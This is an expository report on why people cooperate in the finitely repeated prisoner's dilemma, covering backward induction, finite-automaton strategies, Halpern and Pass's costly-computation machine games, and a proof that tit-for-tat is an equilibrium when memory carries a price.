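# Explaining Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the Cost of Computation

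## The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and the strategies that play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the finitely repeated version, the same two players play this game a fixed number of times, which both know from the start. Standard game theory predicts defection in every round, even in a game of a hundred rounds, but people often cooperate in experiments. One family of explanations starts from the fact that following a strategy takes memory and computation. If players have limited amounts of these, or if using them lowers their payoffs, a simple cooperative strategy may be the best one available to them.

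Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 at the Rand Corporation, a centre for military research, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the familiar story came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

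### One round

This report uses the following payoffs from *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) as its standard ones. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = −3), the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T = 5), and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (S = −5). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

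If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets −3 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defection gives Row 2 more whatever Column does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 2 by defecting, even though the other would lose 8.

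### A known number of rounds

In the finitely repeated game, the two players play N rounds, see each other's moves after each one, and add up their payoffs. A strategy now fixes a move for every round after every possible record of earlier rounds. A player in a five-round game has over two billion strategies, as Rasmusen (2005) notes in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. For a hundred rounds, the number of strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books, according to Neyman in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*.

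Nobody can compare that many plans one at a time, so game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which starts from the last round and works back to the first.

In round N, the last round, past earnings only add a constant to what each player earns, which does not change anyone's preferences. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show this for a two-round game, and the same holds for the standard payoffs. If both players cooperated in round 1, each has 3, and the possible totals after round 2 are 6 each if both cooperate, 8 for the defector and −2 for the cooperator if only one defects, and 0 each if both defect. Subtracting 3 from every total gives the original table. So both players defect in round N, whatever has happened before.

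In round N−1, both players can foresee this. Nothing either does will change the last round, so the −3 each will get in it is another constant. Round N−1 is therefore also in effect a single prisoner's dilemma, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to round N−2, and so on back to round 1.

The game therefore has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if each is a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when the players follow these strategies. In the only such pair, both players defect after every possible history.

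Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition. It requires best replies only in the game as it actually unfolds, so it allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. In some repeated games, such threats can sustain cooperation. Dall'Ara's *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* gives a two-round game whose single round has only one equilibrium, yet an empty threat sustains different behaviour in round 1. Backward induction alone therefore does not rule out cooperation in Nash equilibria, and the prisoner's dilemma needs a separate argument.

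Rasmusen and Dall'Ara both prove that nobody ever cooperates in a Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game. Suppose somebody did, and consider the last round in which that happens. A player who cooperates in that round could follow the same plan up to it, then defect in it and in every later round. This gains 2 in that round. It loses nothing afterward, because both players were already going to defect and get −3 each per round, and a player who defects never gets less than −3, whatever the other does. The change therefore gains at least 2 overall, so the original plans were not an equilibrium. Threats don't work in this game because the worst punishment available is the mutual defection that would have happened anyway.

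Every Nash equilibrium of the game thus produces defection in every round. The equilibrium strategies can differ only in what they prescribe for situations that never arise. Rasmusen gives the example of a player who defects until the other has cooperated ten times, then cooperates from then on. This strategy is a best response to an opponent who always defects.

Defection is dominant in a single round, but "always defect" is not a dominant strategy of the repeated game, because the best strategy depends on the opponent. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. When N = 10, always defecting against grim trigger earns 5 in the first round and −3 in each of the other nine, a total of −22. Cooperating throughout would earn 30, and cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth would earn 32. The totals are the same against tit-for-tat,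 which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Against someone who cooperates unconditionally, however, always defecting is the best strategy and earns 50.

A plan that copies tit-for-tat for N−1 rounds and defects in the last weakly dominates it, meaning that the plan never does worse and sometimes does better. Halpern and Pass write in passing that tit-for-tat is "dominated by defecting", which is too strong, because always defecting does not dominate it. If always defecting were dominant, no expectation about the other player could justify cooperating even once. But a player who expects to meet tit-for-tat has a strong reason to cooperate until the last round. Two such players cannot both be right about each other, since each plans to defect at the end.

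### An unknown number of rounds

All of this depends on both players knowing which round is the last. An indefinitely repeated game has no such round, because after each round the game continues with a fixed probability. Theorists usually model this as an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff is multiplied for each round it lies in the future. The two descriptions give the same totals, because a payoff that arrives only with probability δ is worth, on average, δ times as much.

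Two players who both use grim trigger can then cooperate in equilibrium. A player who defects gains 2 now but gets −3 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 6 each time. The discounted value of those losses is 6δ/(1−δ), which is at least 2 when δ ≥ 1/4. (Rasmusen does the same calculation with other payoffs and gets a threshold of 1/2.) The threshold is also 1/4 for two players who use tit-for-tat, but their equilibrium is less robust. If one of them defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat, they alternate between payoffs of 5 and −5, and the injured player would have done better to ignore the defection. For this reason, as Rasmusen points out, tit-for-tat is almost never subgame perfect.

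A game with a continuation probability of 1/4 lasts one and a third rounds on average, yet it can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, while a game of exactly one thousand rounds cannot. Cooperation therefore depends much less on the game's expected length than on whether the players know of a last possible round. Rasmusen observes that a game that will stop "at some uncertain date before round 1,000" belongs with the finite games, since the players know that round 1,000 would be the last if they reached it, and backward induction can start from there.

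The folk theorem generalises the result. If δ is close enough to 1, every pair of average payoffs is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, provided that the players can reach it by some pattern of play and that it gives each of them more than the other could hold them down to. With the standard payoffs, a player can be held down to −3, so constant cooperation qualifies, as do long cycles of mutual defection with an occasional cooperative round. Theory is therefore too restrictive when the number of rounds is known, since it allows only defection, and too permissive when the number is unknown, since it allows almost anything.

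Discounting does not sustain cooperation when the number of rounds is known, because Dall'Ara's proof that all Nash equilibria lead to defection also holds for discounted payoffs. Discounting does make the gain from defecting in the last round very small. Seen from round 1, the extra 2 points in round N are worth 2δ^(N−1), or about 0.011 when δ = 0.9 and N = 50. In the standard analysis, even a gain this small is enough to rule out an equilibrium, because players lose no points by working out and carrying out the better plan.

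### Strategies as machines

To ask what a plan costs to carry out, one needs a way of writing plans down that shows how much machinery each of them takes. The usual choice is the finite automaton, more exactly the Moore machine, which Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, took over from the theory of computing. It has four parts:

- a finite set of states
- one state marked as the initial state
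- an output rule, which assigns a move (cooperate or defect) to each state
- a transition rule, which gives the next state for each combination of the present state and the other player's move.

The machine starts in its initial state and makes that state's move in round 1. After each round, it goes to the state that the transition rule specifies given the other player's move, and makes the new state's move in the next round. The current state is its only memory, so if two histories lead to the same state, the machine treats them alike from then on.

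A machine's size is its number of states. The table shows four small machines that come up often. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. Each state is named after the move the machine plays in it, and the initial state comes first.

| Strategy | Size | State | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | C | C | C |
| Always defect | 1 | D | D | D |
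| Tit-for-tat | 2 | C | C | D |
| | | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | 2 | C | C | D |
| | | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in one transition. From its defecting state, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the other player cooperates, while grim trigger never does. Both have two states, so they are equally complex by this measure. Punishing for a fixed number of rounds takes more states. Rubinstein's example is a machine that answers a defection with three rounds of defection and then returns to cooperation. It needs four states, one for cooperating and three to keep track of the punishment.

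The measure counts every state, including those a machine never enters during a game. When two copies of tit-for-tat meet, both stay in their cooperating state, so a one-state machine that always cooperates would make the same moves. Tit-for-tat has its second state only in case the other player defects. Once each state reduces a player's payoff, it matters whether unused states should count.

Counting rounds adds a lot of complexity by this measure. The plan that did best against tit-for-tat and grim trigger above was to cooperate for N−1 rounds and defect in round N. Both opponents cooperate in every round against this plan, so the machine playing it always receives the same signal, and each state always leads to the same next state.

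When N = 4, the required moves are C, C, C, D, and a machine needs four states to play them. If it has only three, one must be a defecting state, which leaves two cooperating states, A and B. The machine has to cooperate three times, so by round 3 it must have been in A or B for a second time. If it went from A to B and back to A, it will keep alternating between them. If it stayed in A or stayed in B, it will remain there. Either way, it can't reach the defecting state in round 4. With a third cooperating state, it can go through the three in order and then defect.

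The same reasoning works for any N. A machine with fewer than N states must be in the same state in two different rounds, i and j, with i before j. Since the signal never changes, the machine makes the same moves from round i on as from round j on. If it defects in round N, which is N−j rounds after round j, it must also defect N−j rounds after round i, which is before round N. But the plan calls for cooperation in every round before N. Neyman's survey gives the general principle that the smallest machine for a strategy has as many states as there are different plans for the rest of the game that the strategy can leave a player with. Here there are N such plans, from "cooperate N−1 more times, then defect" down to "defect now".

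In a hundred-round game against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 300 with two states, and the best reply earns 302 with a hundred. How much complexity the other 98 states add depends on the measure. A counter that runs to a hundred fits into seven bits, so the two strategies are much closer in bits of memory than in number of states. By either measure, the best reply, which makes cooperation unravel, is more complex.

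### The puzzle, and two ways of bringing in computation

People who play the repeated game for a known number of rounds often cooperate, sometimes for nearly all of it. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not play the equilibrium in 1950, and by 1982 *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, by the economists Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, could describe some cooperation as a common finding in experiments. Halpern and Pass find it hard to call such players irrational, because they do so much better than players who always defect. The comparison is fair for pairs of players, since with the standard payoffs two cooperators finish ten rounds with 30 points each and two defectors with −30 each. But it doesn't explain why either player cooperates to the end, when each could have had 32 by defecting in the last round. An explanation has to show why players forgo those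 2 extra points, or why they never consider them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, suggested a reason of the second kind when he commented on a draft of Flood's report. He doubted that human players could reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves.

Theorists have since built limits on computation into the game in two ways. One is to cap the size of the machines that players may use. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman kept the assumption that players maximise their payoffs and know everything about the game, and added only a bound on the complexity of their strategies. Such a bound might help sustain cooperation because, by the counting argument, a player with fewer than N states cannot cooperate with a steady cooperator until the last round and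 then defect. Neyman's result is much more general and allows bounds far larger than N.

The other way, Rubinstein's, is to let players use any machine they like but subtract a small amount from their payoffs for each state they maintain, whether or not they ever use it. The penalty applies to running a rule of behaviour, not to finding the best one. Both approaches go back to Herbert Simon's argument in the 1950s that economics should account for people's limited means of reaching decisions, and to Robert Aumann's suggestion in 1981 that finite automata could represent such limits in repeated games. Neyman's caps make cooperation possible in a finite game where it had been impossible, but Rubinstein's penalty, applied to the infinitely repeated game, rules out the constant cooperation that the folk theorem had allowed.

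## Games in which players choose machines and pay for computation

Neyman and Rubinstein both measured a strategy's complexity by its number of states. This works for a finite automaton, which does the same small amount of work in every round. But the size of an ordinary computer program is a poor guide to how hard it is to run, because a short program can run for a very long time, and can be quick on one input and slow on another. The computer scientists Halpern and Pass first drafted a more general model in 2007, and the *Journal of Economic Theory* published it in 2015. Their players may choose any program, and its cost can depend on its input.

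### Putting a price on a strategy

*An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, illustrates the basic idea with a simpler model from the same period. Each player in an ordinary game chooses a strategy, and the strategy's fixed cost is subtracted from that player's payoff. In their example, two people play computer chess for a prize of $100,000. Each must first buy a program, either A for $10,000 or B for $50,000. White wins 55% of games when both use A and 51% when both use B, but a player with B usually beats a player with A. The table gives each player's average winnings after paying for the program, in thousands of dollars, with White's first.

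| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| **White buys B** | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points whatever Black buys. That gain is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White buys A. Black gains 42 points from B, worth $42,000, so Black buys B. In the only equilibrium, Black wins 87% of the time, even though both players face the same prices and White has the advantage when the programs are equal.

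The earlier models fit this pattern. Neyman's cap amounts to a cost of zero for machines up to a certain size and an infinite cost for larger ones, while a charge for states is a cost that rises with size. But the model of Ben-Sasson and colleagues requires a cost that does not depend on the opponent, so unlike the model of Halpern and Pass, it can't handle a player who rents a computer by the hour and pays more when the opponent prolongs the game.

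### The parts of a machine game

A machine game has five parts:

- **Players.**
- **Types.** A player's type is that player's private information, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. Nature has a type too, which covers facts that no player sees.
- **Permitted machines.** These are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Unlike a finite automaton, a Turing machine has unlimited space to write on. It reads its player's type, may toss coins, and produces an action.
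- **A complexity function for each player.** It assigns a whole number to each combination of a machine and the input that the machine reads.
- **A utility function for each player.** It gives the player's payoff, which depends on the types, the actions and the complexities of all the machines.

The complexity function can measure running time, memory, program length or the number of states. The utility function turns this measurement into a gain or a loss, so 500 steps of running time might lower a player's utility by half a point in one game and have no effect in another. Because a player's utility can depend on everyone's complexity, the model also covers races, in which a player cares only about finishing before a rival.

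A player's expected utility is the average payoff over all types and coin tosses, after any complexity costs. If U stands for this average, a set of machines is a Nash equilibrium when every player i, with machine Mᵢ, satisfies

U(Mᵢ, the others' machines) ≥ U(M′ᵢ, the others' machines)

for every other permitted machine M′ᵢ. The condition is the usual one, except that costs are already inside U. A machine that makes worse moves can now be a best reply if it is cheap enough.

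So far each machine acts only once. To describe a repeated game, Halpern and Pass let the machines exchange messages with a mediator, which is itself a machine. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's machine sends "cooperate" or "defect", the mediator passes the move on to the other machine, and the next round begins. Players need no types, and their payoffs depend on the whole record of moves and on the machines' complexities. Because a machine's complexity can depend on the moves it has seen, a designer could penalize a machine for a punishment only when it carries the punishment out, or penalize it for every state, as Rubinstein did. For the prisoner's dilemma, Halpern and Pass use a simpler rule, a single penalty on any machine that carries information from one round to the next. With this penalty, tit-for-tat can be played in equilibrium.

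In *Sequential equilibrium in computational games*, Halpern and Pass (2019) later studied sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It is harder to define when computation lowers a player's payoff, because the player may then rationally choose to forget information.

### Deciding whether a number is prime

Computation costs can change the best choice even when there is only one player. In an example from Halpern and Pass, the player receives a random odd number and may say whether it is prime or composite. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the only equilibrium is to work out the answer, however long the number is.

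In the machine-game version, the number is odd and lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. A machine that runs for less than two units of time costs nothing, and a slower one costs 2. Giving the same answer to every number takes one unit, but testing whether a number is prime takes more than two. About one in 35 of these numbers is prime, which gives the following averages.

| Machine | Average before costs | Cost | Average after costs |
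|---|---|---|---|
| Test the number, then answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always answer "prime" | about −971 | 0 | about −971 |
| Always answer "composite" | about −27 | 0 | about −27 |
| Always decline | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Declining is best. If a faster computer brought the cost of testing below 1, testing would be best again.

Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the numbers get long. With their payoffs, this is right only up to about 2,900 binary digits. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and beyond that length fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so answering "composite" without testing the number earns more on average than declining.

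The example also breaks a rule of ordinary games with private information, where a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type the player might have. If the number is prime, the machine that always answers "prime" earns 2 without computing anything, while the machine that declines earns 1. But the player has to pick one machine for every possible number, and a machine that answers correctly for all of them has to do the computing.

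The player who declines knows, without testing any number, what testing would cost and that it isn't worth it. Halpern and Pass assume more generally that all players know what every machine costs on every input. Players can also choose from every permitted machine from the start, and comparing them and picking the best is free. Halpern and Pass defend this assumption for players with enough experience of the game, but admit that it leaves out real work, such as a chess player's search for interesting lines of play. Their model can let a player be unsure how long a machine will run, by making the machine's complexity depend on nature's type. The player then needs the probability that the machine will stop within, say, 10,000 steps, and working that out is also computation. A modeller can add a flat charge for switching from a familiar machine, but deciding whether to switch remains free.

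### Rock-paper-scissors when randomising has a cost

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any ordinary game with finitely many players and moves, provided that players may randomise, but a machine game may have none. Halpern and Pass give an example based on rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, both players choose each move with probability one third. The machine version adds a cost of 1 for any machine that randomises and no cost for a machine that always makes the same move.

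This game has no equilibrium. Before costs, a random mix earns the average of what its moves earn against the opponent, so at least one of those moves earns as much as the mix does. A player who randomises would do better to play that move every time, which keeps the payoff and saves the cost of randomising. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, any player who isn't winning can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

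A cost of a thousandth of a point would have the same effect. When the opponent plays each move a third of the time, all three moves are equally good, so it ordinarily makes no difference whether a player randomises. Any cost of randomising gives the player a reason not to.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when there is no direct charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later ones are not. A machine that tosses at most k fair coins can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and one third is never one of these. The machine could toss two coins, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and toss again after the fourth. But this gives exact thirds only if there is no limit on the number of tosses, so it will sometimes use steps that are charged for. The machine could come extremely close to exact thirds within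 the free steps, but an exact equilibrium requires exact thirds.

Halpern and Pass connect this with real players, who find it hard to behave randomly, and with rock-paper-scissors tournaments, whose champions evidently don't play uniformly at random. The link is loose, because a game without an equilibrium gives no prediction of what the champions do instead. They go further with tennis, where professional servers switch between left and right too often for their choices to be random. They describe an equilibrium in which the server uses an imperfect method of randomising that takes little computation, and the receiver finds it too much effort to detect the pattern.

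A Nash equilibrium may not exist even when the players are limited to a finite set of machines. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) give each of two players a fixed number of computing steps, say 100. The players first play matching pennies, in which one wins if their choices match and the other if they differ. Each then prints as many characters as the remaining steps allow, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Tossing a coin uses up a step, so a player who tosses one could instead build in a fixed best reply, do at least as well at matching pennies, and print an extra character. The extra character can turn a narrow loss of the bonus into a tie, or a tie into a win. If the player who randomises is already winning the bonus, the opponent has left steps unused and can gain by using them. If neither player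 randomises, the loser at matching pennies will switch. Nash's theorem relies on every mix of best replies being a best reply itself, which can fail here because mixing uses up steps.

### Other standard results that fail

The revelation principle is a basic tool for designing auctions and other institutions. Roughly, it says that whatever players can achieve in equilibrium with the help of a trusted mediator, they can also achieve by truthfully telling a mediator everything they know. Halpern and Pass show that this fails when communicating can lower a player's payoff. In their example, two players each hold a binary number of 1,000 digits, and the numbers are either identical or agree in at most ten places. Each player earns 1 for correctly guessing which is the case, provided that player has sent at most eleven digits. A mediator can always tell them the answer by comparing the first eleven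 digits of each number, but players who send their whole numbers lose the payoff.

Making computation easier for a player can also leave that player worse off. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a game in which two players each choose whether to factor a large number. Anyone who factors it gets 1. A player who leaves the work to the other gets 3, and if nobody does it both lose 10. Suppose that player 1's computer cannot factor the number and player 2's can do so without reducing player 2's payoff. Player 2 then has to do it, and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 acquires an equally good computer, new equilibria appear in which player 1 gets only 1, because the old computer had made it credible that player 1 would never do the work. Seeman proves that this cannot happen in two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game,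 so a player in it could in principle benefit from having limited computing ability.

### When an equilibrium must exist

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, meaning that a machine can toss coins to select a deterministic machine from a list, run it, and pay only for that one. A random mix then costs the average of its parts, as it does for Ben-Sasson and colleagues. The theorem also requires a finite list, a finite set of types, and computable payoffs and probabilities, which means that a program can calculate them to any accuracy.

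The proof starts by treating each machine on the list as a single move. The payoff for each combination of moves is the average payoff of those machines after costs. This is an ordinary finite game, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. (With costly randomising, the proof would fail here, because a mix would cost more than the average of its parts.)

The equilibrium might still require probabilities that no program can compute. To show that it need not, Halpern and Pass write the conditions for equilibrium as a finite list of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, such a list has a solution in the computable numbers if it has one in the real numbers. So at least one equilibrium uses only computable probabilities.

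Finally, a machine must be able to choose at random with exactly those probabilities. It can toss coins to generate the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, stopping once the digits determine which action's interval contains the number. For rock-paper-scissors, the intervals are the three thirds. The machine plays rock if the first two digits are 00, since the number is then below one quarter, and scissors if they are 11, since the number is then above three quarters. After 01 or 10, it needs more digits. It will stop with probability 1, but there is no limit on the number of tosses it may need, so the time spent tossing must also be free.

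The machines can have different costs. If playing rock cost 0.3 and the other moves were free, both players would still play rock a third of the time in equilibrium, but they would play paper about 23% of the time and scissors about 43%. Free randomising is more plausible on an interpretation due to Aumann, in which each player uses a fixed strategy and the probabilities describe what the others believe about it, so nobody has to randomise.

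The repeated prisoner's dilemma usually has an equilibrium when players pay for computation. Always defecting is a best reply to itself even without computation costs, so two machines that always defect are in equilibrium whenever no other machine has a lower cost. Computation costs can explain cooperation only if they add a cooperative equilibrium.

### The objection that costs can explain anything

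It is too easy to explain behavior by adding a cost of computation, because the costs can be chosen to produce the behavior. Consider ten rounds with the standard payoffs, and a machine that cooperates in rounds 2, 3, 5 and 7 and defects in the others. A player's total is always between −50 and 50, so changing strategy can gain at most 100 points. If every other machine costs 101 points and this one is free, both players will use it, whatever each expects the other to do. They will then cooperate only in prime-numbered rounds, and the cost of computation will seem to explain why.

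The same trick works in general, as Halpern and Pass point out. For any game without computational costs, a modeller can turn any strategies that Turing machines can carry out into an equilibrium, and even into dominant strategies, by making all other strategies costly enough. *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, an earlier draft by Halpern and Pass (2008), places only one general restriction on complexity, which is that only a machine that does nothing may have a complexity of zero. This does not block the trick, since the utility function can attach any loss to any complexity. The framework alone rules out almost no behaviour, so it cannot explain cooperation or any other behaviour.

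Their direct reply is that people keep to strategies they know are not the best, because changing is a bother. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a cost of switching protects any habit equally well and so cannot explain why the habit is cooperation. They give a better answer in the introduction to the published paper, where they say that restrictions on behaviour come from specific and "arguably natural" costs, such as a charge for memory or for randomising, and are not meant to come from the framework itself.

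Another of their examples shows how such a cost can lead to predictions about behavior. A person has to guess a hidden fact from a series of unreliable signals, and reading each signal takes a little effort. After a certain number of signals, reading another would improve the guess too little to justify the effort, so the person ignores the rest. This resembles the way people give too much weight to first impressions. The example also leads to the prediction that people will stop sooner when signals are harder to read.

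Ordinary rational choice theory faces a similar problem. Rubinstein (1998) observes in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* that one can explain any single choice by supposing that the person liked that option best. The theory has content because the same preferences must also explain choices from other sets of options. Costs of computation need a similar constraint. A cost for memory should apply to every strategy that uses memory, including those that would undermine the result, and it should also apply in other games.

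Rubinstein also warns of "a strong sense of arbitrariness" once modellers give up full rationality, because infinitely many plausible models could then account for the same facts. His own results depend on how he measures complexity, which he counts as a merit because the measure ought to reflect what players actually find difficult. Choosing such a measure requires evidence about players. Herbert Simon complained, in letters that Rubinstein quotes in the book, that economics needed evidence about which models were worth building more than it needed new models. Rubinstein replied that his models were meant to clarify concepts and did not have to predict behaviour. Halpern and Pass cannot give the same reply, because they offer their model as an explanation of what people do in experiments.

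Anyone who defends the explanation therefore has to justify a particular cost without appealing to the cooperation it is supposed to explain. The cost has to be for something that people also find hard in other tasks, and it has to outweigh what a player could gain by defecting at the end. If the explanation is right, people should cooperate less when the task is made easier. Halpern and Pass did not measure any such cost. They listed experiments to determine it, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other games, as future work.

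## Why tit-for-tat is an equilibrium when memory has a price

Halpern and Pass explain cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma by penalizing only the use of memory. A player loses at least α points for using a machine that carries any information from one round to the next, and there is no penalty for a machine that carries none. With this penalty, it can be a Nash equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat, and they then cooperate in every round, including the last, although both know when the game will end. Theorists had already found cooperative equilibria by limiting the size of the players' machines. Halpern and Pass doubt that those equilibria explain what people do, because they require large automata, whereas tit-for-tat is a very simple rule.

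### The premises

The result holds for N rounds with the standard payoffs, under four conditions:

- Before each round after the first, each player receives the other's last move as a signal.
- A machine that uses memory pays at least α, where α ≥ 2δ^N, and a memoryless machine pays nothing.
- The discount factor δ is between 0.5 and 1.
- N is greater than 2.

Tit-for-tat has no memory cost because the player needs only the other's last move, which the signal provides. The player defects if the signal is "defected" and cooperates otherwise, including in round 1, when there is no signal yet. In Rubinstein's automata, tit-for-tat has two states because the machine has to store the other's last move itself, so charging for states leads to different results. Grim trigger also has two states, but it needs memory even with the signal, because it must remember an old defection to keep defecting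 after the other player has gone back to cooperating.

The signal must contain only the other player's last move. If it listed all of that player's moves so far, its length would reveal the round number, and a machine could defect in round N without using memory to count rounds. A visible counter of the remaining rounds would have the same effect, and Halpern and Pass suggest adding one to an experiment to test their explanation.

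They multiply the payoff from round m by δ^m, so even the round 1 payoff is discounted slightly. If round 1 counted in full, as in the earlier calculations, the charge would have to be at least 2δ^(N−1).

### The proof

Proving that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium requires showing that no machine does better against it than tit-for-tat itself, once the cost of memory is subtracted. The calculations are short because the standard payoffs are additive. Each payoff is the sum of an amount that depends only on the player's own move and an amount that depends only on the opponent's. Starting from mutual defection at −3 each, a player who switches to cooperation lowers their own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 8. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) studies games of this kind.

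Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection in the next round. Compared with cooperating throughout, then, a player facing tit-for-tat changes the total by

- 2δ^k − 8δ^(k+1) for each defection in a round k before the last
- 2δ^N for a defection in round N, because no round is left for the answer.

Against tit-for-tat, defecting before the last round, N, loses points whenever δ is above 1/4. If memory were free, the best reply would therefore be to cooperate until round N and then defect, which would gain 2δ^N.

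To carry out that plan, a machine has to count rounds. It receives the same signal every round until the end, so it needs memory to detect that round N has arrived. This memory lowers its payoff by at least α. No machine can gain more than 2δ^N against tit-for-tat, so if α ≥ 2δ^N, no machine gains overall by using memory.

This leaves the memoryless machines, which pay nothing. Suppose that a machine first defects in some round k < N. The cheapest way for it to continue is to cooperate again until the last round and then defect. It finishes behind tit-for-tat by

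8δ^(k+1) − 2δ^k − 2δ^N.

Round N comes no earlier than round k+1, so 2δ^N is at most 2δ^(k+1). The machine therefore loses at least 6δ^(k+1) − 2δ^k, the bound Halpern and Pass use. With δ = 0.9, the loss is at least 3.06 if the first defection comes in round 1 of a ten-round game, and at least 1.32 if it comes in round 9.

When N > 2, a deterministic memoryless machine cannot wait until round N to defect for the first time. As long as it cooperates, it receives the signal "cooperated" in every round from the second on, so if that signal makes it defect, it will do so in round 2. In a two-round game, round 2 is the last round, so a machine that cooperates when there is no signal and defects otherwise gains from defecting in the last round without using memory. Tit-for-tat is then not an equilibrium, however high the charge for memory.

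A randomising machine might defect for the first time in round N by luck. Let p be the probability that it does. It was at least as likely to defect for the first time in round N−1, because the signal was the same and it had to get through one round fewer without defecting. So along with a chance p of gaining 2δ^N, it runs at least a chance p of losing 6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1). Added together, these come to

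p(2δ^N − 6δ^N + 2δ^(N−1)) = pδ^(N−1)(2 − 4δ).

This is negative when δ > 0.5. Any still earlier defections only add to the loss, which completes the proof.

A machine that relies on luck does badly. For example, consider one that cooperates in round 1, defects after 10% of cooperative signals, and always cooperates after a defection. In a ten-round game with δ = 0.9, it gains 0.06 points on average by defecting in round 10 and loses 2.25 by defecting earlier.

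The threshold of 0.5 comes from the proof's assumption that a machine plays optimally after an early defection, which a memoryless machine usually can't do. Adding up the gain and loss from each defection separately shows that any δ above 1/3 is enough with the standard payoffs. Below 1/3, tit-for-tat fails in a three-round game because a free machine that cooperates once and then defects twice does better against it.

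### How large the charge has to be

The table gives the smallest sufficient charge when δ = 0.9, next to what each player earns when both use tit-for-tat.

| Rounds (N) | Each player's total | Smallest sufficient α | α as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.59 | 0.70 | 4.0% |
| 30 | 25.86 | 0.085 | 0.33% |
| 50 | 26.86 | 0.010 | 0.04% |

The required charge shrinks quickly as the game gets longer, because the gain from defecting in the last round shrinks too. Halpern and Pass conclude that for any positive charge, however small, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough. With δ = 0.9, a charge of 0.1 is enough for games of at least 29 rounds, and a charge of 0.01 is enough for games of at least 51.

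The charge for memory can be this small because it only has to deter defection in the last round. Tit-for-tat's punishments already make defection unattractive in every earlier round.

For a fixed charge, the same condition fails in short games. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, a player in a game of 28 rounds or fewer would rather accept the charge for a counter and defect at the end. If the charge is flat, backward induction can start again. An opponent who expects a defection in round N will want to defect in round N−1, and a player who already has a counter can defect earlier at no extra charge. The explanation so implies that cooperation should be easier to sustain in longer games, even when everybody knows their length.

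### If the signal is not free

Tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium if it costs anything more than always cooperating. Suppose players have to remember the other's last move themselves, so tit-for-tat needs memory, which costs α points. Against a tit-for-tat player, a machine that always cooperates makes the same moves as tit-for-tat would but needs no memory, so it scores α points more.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a shorter version of the argument that omits the signal and describes tit-for-tat as needing "very little memory". But the argument works only if tit-for-tat needs no memory at all, or if players are charged only for memory beyond what it needs.

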